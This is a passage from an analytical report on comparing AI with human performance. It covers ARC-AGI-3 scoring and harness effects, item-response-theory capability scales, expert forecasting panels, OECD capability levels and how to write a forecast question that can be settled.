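The weights add up to 21, so the game score is 11.67 / 21 = 56%. The AI completed levels with a combined weight of 15, which caps its score at 15 / 21 = 71%, but the score is already below that cap. The AI finished 83% of the levels, and on those levels the human baseline was 83% of the AI's action count. The score is below 83% mostly because of the squaring and the large weight of the missed level.

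The paper's text limits a level's score to 115%, but its formula caps the ratio before squaring it, which allows scores up to 132%. With the 115% limit, the invented game would score 53%.

To save money, the Foundation stops an AI once it uses five times the baseline number of actions on a level. It calls the effect on scores negligible, since a level completed that slowly would earn at most 4%. But the levels come in order, so an AI that is slow to work out the rules never reaches the later levels, where it might have been efficient.

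### What a person would score

When the benchmark launched, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led the four frontier models with 0.50%, and xAI's Grok-4.20 came last with 0.10%. An AI that completes only the first level of a six-level game, at the human baseline, earns 1/21, or about 5%, for that game. If it did this in one game out of ten and completed nothing in the others, it would score about 0.5% overall.

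The Foundation compared these results with the claim that people can solve 100% of the games. This is true in the sense that at least two people solved each game, but most attempts failed. On the 25 public games, ARC Prize lists 342 attempts, of which 145 (42%) were complete solutions. All ten people who tried r11l solved it, while only 2 of 14 solved bp35.

In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates from the Foundation's logs that the average tester scored 48% on these public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but the estimate is plausible because people who get stuck lose the later levels, which carry the most weight, and about half of those who complete a level need more actions than the median. GPT-5.6 Sol's best score on the same games was 38.3%, which is 80% of the average tester's estimated score, not 38% of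 human level.

momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, a forum post, objects that the baseline counts only people who succeeded. This matters most on the last level, where only the best players are left. In bp35 just two people set the standard for the level with the greatest weight, so the reference group changes from nearly everyone who tried the game to its two strongest players. The post is harsher than the evidence justifies in comparing the method to p-hacking (searching for an analysis that gives the desired result), since the Foundation publishes its formula and its human data for the public games. But "100% of human level" here means roughly the level of a typical successful player, which is well above a typical member of the public.

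The post is also right that the score can hardly reflect performance above the human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that one version of the model scored 98.6%, although it used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. An AI that needed a tenth of the human actions would score 100% at most.

Even a perfect score doesn't guarantee parity with people on every level, although the Foundation describes it that way. Under the published formula, an AI that beats the baseline by at least 15% on the first five levels scores 132% on each of them. It can then take twice as many actions as people on the sixth level and still score 100% for the game.

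### What the harness changes

By November 2026 the top scores had risen from under 1% to 100%, but only in one of two harnesses. The standard harness shows the model its past moves and the notes it chose to write, but discards its private reasoning after each action and drops the oldest part of the record when it grows too long. The provider adapter keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move and summarises old material, as the companies' own products do.

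| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 79% or 81.2% | 97.7% |

Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the figures for Gemini and GPT-6.2, as well as 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives 79% for Fable. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.7% for Fable without naming the harness, though a score that far above the other two presumably comes from the adapter. Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness, while GPT-6.2 Astra leads on the adapter.

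The difference comes mostly from memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game again on every move, because the standard harness discarded the reasoning behind its earlier moves. Keeping that reasoning and summarising old context raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. People at the testing centre could remember their earlier reasoning, so this setup seems closer to the conditions of the human baseline.

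The Foundation argues that the standard harness gives every company's model the same interface, and that a truly general AI should cope with it. It also had reason to distrust help from outside the model, which may work only where its designers' strategies happen to fit. Researchers at Duke University built a harness around three of the public games. In a variant of another game, it raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1%, but in bp35 the same model scored 0.0% with or without it. The provider adapter isn't built for these games, so the objection applies to it much less. The Foundation now reports both results.

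The Duke result also bears on whether models fail because they misread the grid. The Foundation concluded that they don't, since Opus 4.6 could solve a game from the same kind of input once it had a good strategy. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* disagrees, stating in its subtitle that perception, not planning, governs performance on ARC-AGI-3. If this is right, low scores partly reflect difficulty in reading a picture as rows of numbers, which the human testers never had to do.

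Scores from different dates are comparable only if the models used the same harness. With the standard harness, the score on the private games rose about eightfold, from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. Comparing Sol's 7.8% with the 99.9% Astra scored with a different harness makes the increase nearly thirteenfold. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for declaring the AGI era based on the 99.9% score. ARC Prize considers Astra a major advance but does not claim that it is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

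### Fewer moves, more money

ARC Prize also published the cost of each run, another measure of efficiency. On the adapter, GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 private games, or $342 per game. Human players cost $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra needed about half as many moves as people but cost 27 times as much. If people solved 42% of the private games, as they did the public ones, each solution would cost about $35 including the bonus, and the ratio would fall to about 10.

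The Foundation also makes a more extreme comparison, setting Astra's bill against the price of the electricity needed to match the energy a brain uses, about 0.067 cents per game. By that measure, Astra is roughly 500,000 times as expensive. As with the brain's operations per second, the result depends on which human figure is chosen. A wage is the right comparison for an employer, and brain energy may interest someone designing chips.

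More thinking per move can also save money. On the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% for $38,166 at its "low" reasoning setting and 62.7% for $26,098 at its highest, probably because a model that works out a game sooner makes fewer moves and has less to reread. More reasoning didn't always raise the score, though. Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off, twice its score at "low".

ARC Prize's analysis leaves only clock time out of its comparison with people. The adapter runs finished about 3.7 times as fast as the standard ones, but the analysis gives no time per game. We therefore can't tell whether Astra was faster than the typical human attempt, which lasted 7.4 minutes.

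## Forecasts of when AI passes human levels

AI models can reach the top scores on a benchmark such as ARC-AGI-3 within months, so a forecaster who follows a single benchmark can soon have no trend to extend. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale, places models and groups of people on it, and forecasts when AI will pass each group. The method comes from school exams.

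### Item response theory

Suppose Anna scores 80% on an easy exam and Ben scores 60% on a harder one. The scores alone can't show who is the better student. Item response theory gives each student an ability and each exam a difficulty, both on the same scale, and links them with an S-shaped curve:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

The slope, a, sets how sharply the exam separates strong students from weak ones. A student whose ability equals the exam's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a student scores 73% if their ability is one unit above the difficulty and 27% if it is one unit below.

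Suppose a third student, Chloe, took both exams and scored 80% on the easy one and 40% on the hard one. With slopes of 1, her results put the hard exam 1.8 units above the easy one in difficulty. Anna has the same ability as Chloe, and Ben is 0.8 units above both. The formula predicts that Ben would score 90% on the easy exam, which he never took.

### Epoch AI's common scale

Exams normally apply the theory to single questions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) instead treats each benchmark as one question and each AI model as a student. It uses existing scores for about 200 models on about 40 benchmarks, and its method can compare two models even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. For multiple-choice benchmarks, the curve starts at the score expected from guessing.

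The leading models gained about 0.6 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch AI publishes an updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5, at medium reasoning, scores 150. The scale's zero is arbitrary, so these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

Ho and colleagues say that describing a model with a single number is an over-simplification. A single number works tolerably for comparing models with each other, because the same tests tend to be hard for different models. It works less well for comparing models with people, because the tests that are hard for people are often different.

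### People as test-takers

In March 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* added groups of people to the scale as if they were models, using human scores from published studies. It drew a straight line through the three best models at each date and extended it into the future.

| Group | Who they are | Position on the scale | When the AI trend crosses it |
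|---|---|---|---|
| Average Human | Mostly online workers | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled Generalist | Educated people outside their own field | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain Expert | Specialists, typically with PhDs | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Committee of Domain Experts | Experts' pooled results | 2.97 | Not given |
| Top Performer | The best individual results | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

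GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, scored 2.81. The 95% confidence interval for when AI reaches the Top Performer level is May 2027 to March 2028.

That interval covers uncertainty about the AI trend but not about the Top Performer level, which is based on two people who each scored 90%. One is the top player of GeoBench, a test of working out where a photo was taken. The other is a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad who took a school mathematics test. No single person is known to have both skills, and choosing a different pair of champions could shift the forecast date by years.

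The dates in the table imply that models gain about 0.8 units a year, but Ho and colleagues found 0.6. At that slower pace, the trend would cross the Top Performer's line in about September 2028, after the end of the interval. This is only a rough check, because the Lab removed some benchmarks and the two scales may no longer have the same units.

The Lab removed eight of the 38 benchmarks because they were designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. With all 38 included, the Average Human scored above the Domain Expert. Studies had mostly given ordinary people the easy tests and experts the hard ones, and the model rated ordinary people highly for passing tests that AI fails. Removing the eight benchmarks is sensible for a scale of technical skill, but it excludes many of the tests on which people do best.

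One reader objected that AI can't have passed domain experts, since domain experts still have jobs. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab replied that its claim covers only short, well-defined test questions, on which real experts scored lower than the leading models. The reply is fair, but the label "Domain Expert level" still suggests a broader ability.

### Four abilities instead of one

At the end of August 2026, the Lab rebuilt the model with four abilities. Each benchmark now has four weights, which set how much each ability counts:

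Expected score = floor + (1 − floor) × S(w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + w₃θ₃ + w₄θ₄ − difficulty)

S is the same S-shaped curve, the θs are the test-taker's four abilities, and the ws are the weights. A strong ability can make up for a weak one. If a test weights two abilities equally, someone with abilities of 3 and −1 is expected to do as well as someone with 1 and 1.

The computer finds the weights, and the Lab then names each ability after the benchmarks that depend on it most.

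| Ability | Typical tests | Leading models in August 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | Abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI-2 | Above the Average Human, around the Skilled Generalist | Domain Expert by spring 2027, Top Performer by mid-2028 |
| Agentic Capabilities | Long tasks in software and remote work | Reaching the Skilled Generalist | Committee of Domain Experts by mid-2027 |
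| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | Specialist science questions, research-level mathematics | Probably above every human group | Already passed |
| Legacy QA | Older question-and-answer tests | Unknown, because no leading model has taken the most typical of them | None |

Passing experts on science benchmarks can mean little. In this part of the analysis, every model since 2023 scores above every human group, including committees of experts. On one chemistry test, specialists with PhDs in the subject scored 43% and the best model 81%. Models have read about all of chemistry, while a chemist knows one area well. The Lab concludes that these benchmarks mostly reward breadth of recall, which is different from doing research.

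### What the assumptions decide

The new model is much better than the single scale at predicting scores the researchers had held back. However, the forecast dates for AI passing human levels depend heavily on factors that the data do not determine.

The Lab has scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, about six per test-taker. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the same calculation produced two different sets of ability estimates.

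To get one answer, the Lab added two assumptions. The first is that each new model in a family, such as the Claude Opus line, is likely to improve on the last, though strong enough data can outweigh this. The second, which holds regardless of the data, is that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at every ability, and a committee is at least as good as its members. The assumption about experts seems reasonable for chemistry but less certain for abstract puzzles, where a chemist might do no better than anyone else with a degree.

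The fixed order matters because many human scores are missing. No Domain Expert in the table took ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 or the third puzzle test that defines Fluid Intelligence. The spring 2027 date therefore depends on an expert level that the Lab inferred from other tests and the fixed order. The three benchmarks that best define Agentic Capabilities have no human scores. The committee that AI should pass by mid-2027 has three results. One is from a mathematics contest, and the other two measure how often experts in finance and law agreed with each other.

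The grouping of people also changed between versions. The Olympiad medallist classed as a Top Performer in March was classed as a Domain Expert by August, with the same score on the same test.

Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six but fitted the scores equally well. In those four, AI is about to pass every human group on agentic tasks but is still below the average person on abstract reasoning. The six-to-four split doesn't mean the majority has a 60% chance of being right, because each run's result depends partly on its starting point.

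On ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning, the best models scored 70% or more by November 2026, even in the standard harness, against an estimated 48% for the average human tester on the public games. This later result is some evidence for the six runs that already had AI above the average person. It doesn't test the spring 2027 date for passing experts, because the human testers were members of the public. But the scores have climbed much less steadily than the straight line the Lab extended.

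### Asking a panel

The Forecasting Research Institute asks people for dates directly through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in the AI industry, members of the public and "superforecasters", who did unusually well in earlier forecasting contests.

For its survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

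- It outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals, judged by their 2025 performance, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these conditional chances by 80% gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

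Khoja, who co-wrote the definition behind the 57% AGI score, gives a 50% chance that a model will score above 95% on it by the end of 2028. Much of the gap between that date and LEAP's 2050 forecast may come from their definitions of AGI. Khoja's requires AI to match a well-educated adult on a set of tests, while LEAP's requires it to beat a top professional in every office job, so one job where AI falls short is enough to delay AGI by LEAP's definition.

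No current measurement tests LEAP's definition directly. GDPval, for instance, covers only 44 occupations and compares the AI with one expert per task. The cost of AI relative to people also varies widely by task. Mercor's accountants cost 49 times as much as Claude Opus 5 for each correct item, while GPT-6 Astra cost 27 times as much as a human player on ARC-AGI-3, far over LEAP's limit.

### Eight-hour tasks

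LEAP also asked when an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured by METR.

| Group | Median year for eight-hour tasks | Median forecast of the 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2030 | 3.4 hours |
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 3.5 hours |
| Public | 2037 | 3 hours |

The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Before it closed, METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes, so AI had already reached roughly the level that the panel expected for a date nearly eight months away.

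Going from 3.1 hours to eight requires about 1.4 doublings. That would take about six months at METR's recent rate of one doubling every 131 days, or nearly ten months at the older rate of one every seven months. Either rate points to late 2026 or early 2027, years before the experts' median forecast of 2030. This calculation starts from one model and uses a growth rate measured at 50% success, so it could easily be wrong by several months, but an error of that size would not close the gap with the experts' forecast.

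It may be hard to tell when AI passes human levels. METR has few tasks that take people eight hours or more, and it warns that it may take time to measure a new model or may not measure it at all. A forecasting question that depends on one organisation's chart also needs a rule for what happens if that organisation stops updating it.

### How earlier forecasts did

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the LEAP panel, compared the panel's forecasts, including his own, with actual results. In 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most panellists, but AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

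AI also beat forecasts on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. Todd's above-average forecast was 23% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year early. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that results on this benchmark outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations.

Todd blames part of his error on treating percentage points as equal steps. He now thinks of a rise from 2% to 4% as the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%. Item response theory supports this, since in a model with a slope of 1 and no guessing, the first rise is 0.7 units of ability and the second is 0.8, while a rise from 10% to 12% is only 0.2. A forecaster who sees a score go from 2% to 4% in a year and expects 6% next is therefore predicting slower progress.

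The largest miss was in mathematics. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the panel gave AI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 20% chance by 2030 of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem such as Navier–Stokes. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026. Todd also cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers whose median estimate for this kind of result was about 2054.

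Events with a 10% chance sometimes happen, so a single surprise is weak evidence against a forecaster. Several misses in the same direction are stronger evidence that the panel was too cautious about benchmarks. Forecasts of other outcomes may not have been too cautious. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, and LEAP's definition of AGI depends on whole jobs.

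### The wording of the question

A forecast can also mislead when a report misstates what the panel was asked. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes a question about whether AI progress by 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid. Panellists estimated what percentage of the 2030 panel would choose "rapid", but the survey report presented their answers as the probability of rapid progress.

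The probability a forecaster gives to rapid progress can differ widely from the share of the panel they expect to call progress rapid. Suppose a forecaster thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to vote "rapid" if it happens and 15% to do so if it doesn't. The expected share of "rapid" votes is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15% = 22.5%, more than twice the probability. The LEAP team corrected the wording of its report but maintained that the problem did not affect the main findings.

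The AGI question avoids this mistake because forecasters estimate the chance of a definite event, a majority vote. The result still depends on who votes. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the equivalent question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that AGI existed. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% by 2030 and 20.5% by 2050, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* Forecasts from LEAP's superforecasters now imply a chance of roughly 40% by 2047. Some of that rise is probably a real change of mind, but the two questions had different definitions and judges.

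### The OECD's levels

The OECD describes AI's abilities in words instead of scoring them. Its indicators cover nine domains, each with five levels of increasing difficulty, and level 5 is meant to represent the full human ability. The table gives an example task at each level in three domains.

| Level | Creativity | Social interaction | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swap an ingredient in a recipe sensibly | Detect that someone is present | Move cereal boxes from known positions |
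| 2 | Paint a current head of state in the style of the Dutch masters | Recognise individuals and use past experience with them | Pick up toy blocks and put them in a container |
| 3 | Win a video game with an unexpected strategy | Take turns at a road junction | Set a table |
| 4 | Write a funny, personal wedding speech | Attract a waiter's attention | Unload a dishwasher |
| 5 | Write an acclaimed international bestseller | Describe a scene from someone else's point of view | Help a person get dressed |

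The OECD rated the best AI at level 3 in creativity and level 2 in the other two. About 30 computer scientists, psychologists and testing specialists built the scales, and another 25 researchers reviewed them. The OECD relied on expert judgement where no good test existed, which was common for creativity and social interaction.

A level can describe abilities that a test misses. Language models easily beat people on written tests of emotional intelligence, but the OECD puts ChatGPT at level 2 in social interaction because the OECD's scale also covers having a body, sensing the mood of a group and keeping a stable identity. Sony's robot dog Aibo is also at level 2. It has a body and basic perception of people, but it solves social problems less well than ChatGPT.

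Levels are also harder to misread as exact measurements, although people can still misuse them. The scale is ordinal, so level 3 out of 5 in creativity does not mean 60% of human creativity, and averaging levels across the nine domains does not give a meaningful number.

The scales have serious weaknesses, however. The human comparison changes from one scale to another. Level 4 in creativity matches the general population and level 5 matches world-class creators, whereas level 5 in vision matches human vision. OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* acknowledges that the scales vary in whether they compare AI with average people or experts. GPT-4 beat 72% of people on the Divergent Association Task, yet AI's creativity rating is below the level of the general population. Both results can be right, because the task is a word test that doesn't measure the ability to judge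 one's own work or adapt it to an occasion.

The ratings are also coarse and slow to change. To earn a level, an AI must perform its tasks robustly and reliably, but the OECD sets no success rate, so two experts could disagree about a robot that completes household tasks half the time. The ratings describe the best performance across all AI systems, so a single system may not have earned all nine. The OECD finalised its ratings in November 2024 and planned the first update for early 2026. By December 2026 the original ratings are two years old and predate nearly all the systems in this report's later results.

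### Four scenarios for 2030

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), an OECD working paper, uses these levels to describe four possible futures. In the one where progress stalls, the levels stay where they were in late 2024.

| Domain | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
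| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The researchers call all four scenarios plausible and give none of them a probability. The experts they interviewed mostly expected something between "slows" and "continues". The scenarios are useful for a government that wants to prepare for several outcomes, but nobody can score them as a forecast, because almost any result in 2030 would fit one of them.

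The scenarios also include task lengths, which we can check sooner. Hobbs and colleagues extended METR's 50% time horizon for software to mid-2030 in four ways:

- If progress stalls, the horizon doubles once more and stops at four hours.
- If it slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, and the horizon reaches two days.
- If it continues, the doubling time stays the same, and the horizon reaches 24 days.
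- If it accelerates, each doubling comes 10% faster than the last, and the horizon passes a month.

The 24 days appear to be 24-hour days, because a two-hour horizon that doubles every seven months reaches about 565 hours after 57 months. That is about 14 working weeks of 40 hours.

Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed the four-hour figure by January 2026, and by May Claude Mythos Preview was at or beyond 16 hours, METR's limit for reliable measurement. If that length doubled every 131 days, AI would reach the two-day mark around the end of 2026 and the 24-day mark in early 2028. "Progress continues" describes a slower pace than the recent one because Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025 and the older doubling time.

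Software is advancing fastest. In the "continues" scenario, simulated robotics reaches a horizon of only two days in 2030, and manipulation rises by one level, to setting a table.

### A forecast that can be settled

"Robots will reach 80% of human performance by 2027", which is close to UBTech's target, gives a number and a date but leaves out everything else. Here is one way to turn it into a question with an answer:

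*Will an independent test completed by 31 December 2027 find that a humanoid robot on sale to the public stacks boxes at 80% or more of the throughput of experienced warehouse workers?*

The question needs rules, and forecasters should see them before they answer:

- Tasks: Take mixed cardboard boxes of 2 to 15 kilograms from a conveyor and stack them on pallets. The testers choose the boxes and don't show them to the manufacturer beforehand.
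- People: 120 warehouse workers from at least three companies, each with a year or more of experience, paid their normal wage.
- Conditions: Each worker does an ordinary eight-hour shift with normal breaks. Five robots each work ten shifts of eight hours in the same warehouse, with no remote control.
- Score: Count correctly stacked boxes per hour of shift, including breaks and battery changes. Damaged or misplaced boxes don't count. For every minute that a person spends helping a robot, subtract the boxes that an average worker would have stacked in that minute. Divide the robots' average by the workers'.
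- Judge: A named testing laboratory with no financial tie to any robot maker, which publishes the raw counts. If it runs no test by the deadline, the question is void.
- Result: The central estimate decides. The laboratory also publishes the 95% confidence interval.

Deducting for errors and human help can change the answer. Suppose the workers average 200 correct boxes an hour and the robots stack 170, or 85%. If 4% of the robots' boxes are wrong, 163 remain. If each robot also needs three minutes of help an hour, subtracting the 10 boxes a worker could have stacked in that time leaves 153. That is 77% of the workers' rate, which changes the answer to no.

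Testing more workers also narrows the range. If individual workers' averages have a standard deviation of 30 boxes an hour, a test with 30 workers would give a range of about 72% to 81%, which includes the 80% threshold, while a test with 120 would give about 74% to 79%. These ranges don't account for differences between the robots, which a test of only five robots would measure poorly.

The organisers should ask a second question, with its own threshold, for factories that care about boxes per day, because a robot could fail one question and pass the other.

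Forecasters can then answer with a probability. One common scoring method squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% would score 0.09 if the answer were no and 0.49 if it were yes. Events with a 30% chance happen three times in ten, so it would take dozens of questions like this to show which forecasters are accurate.
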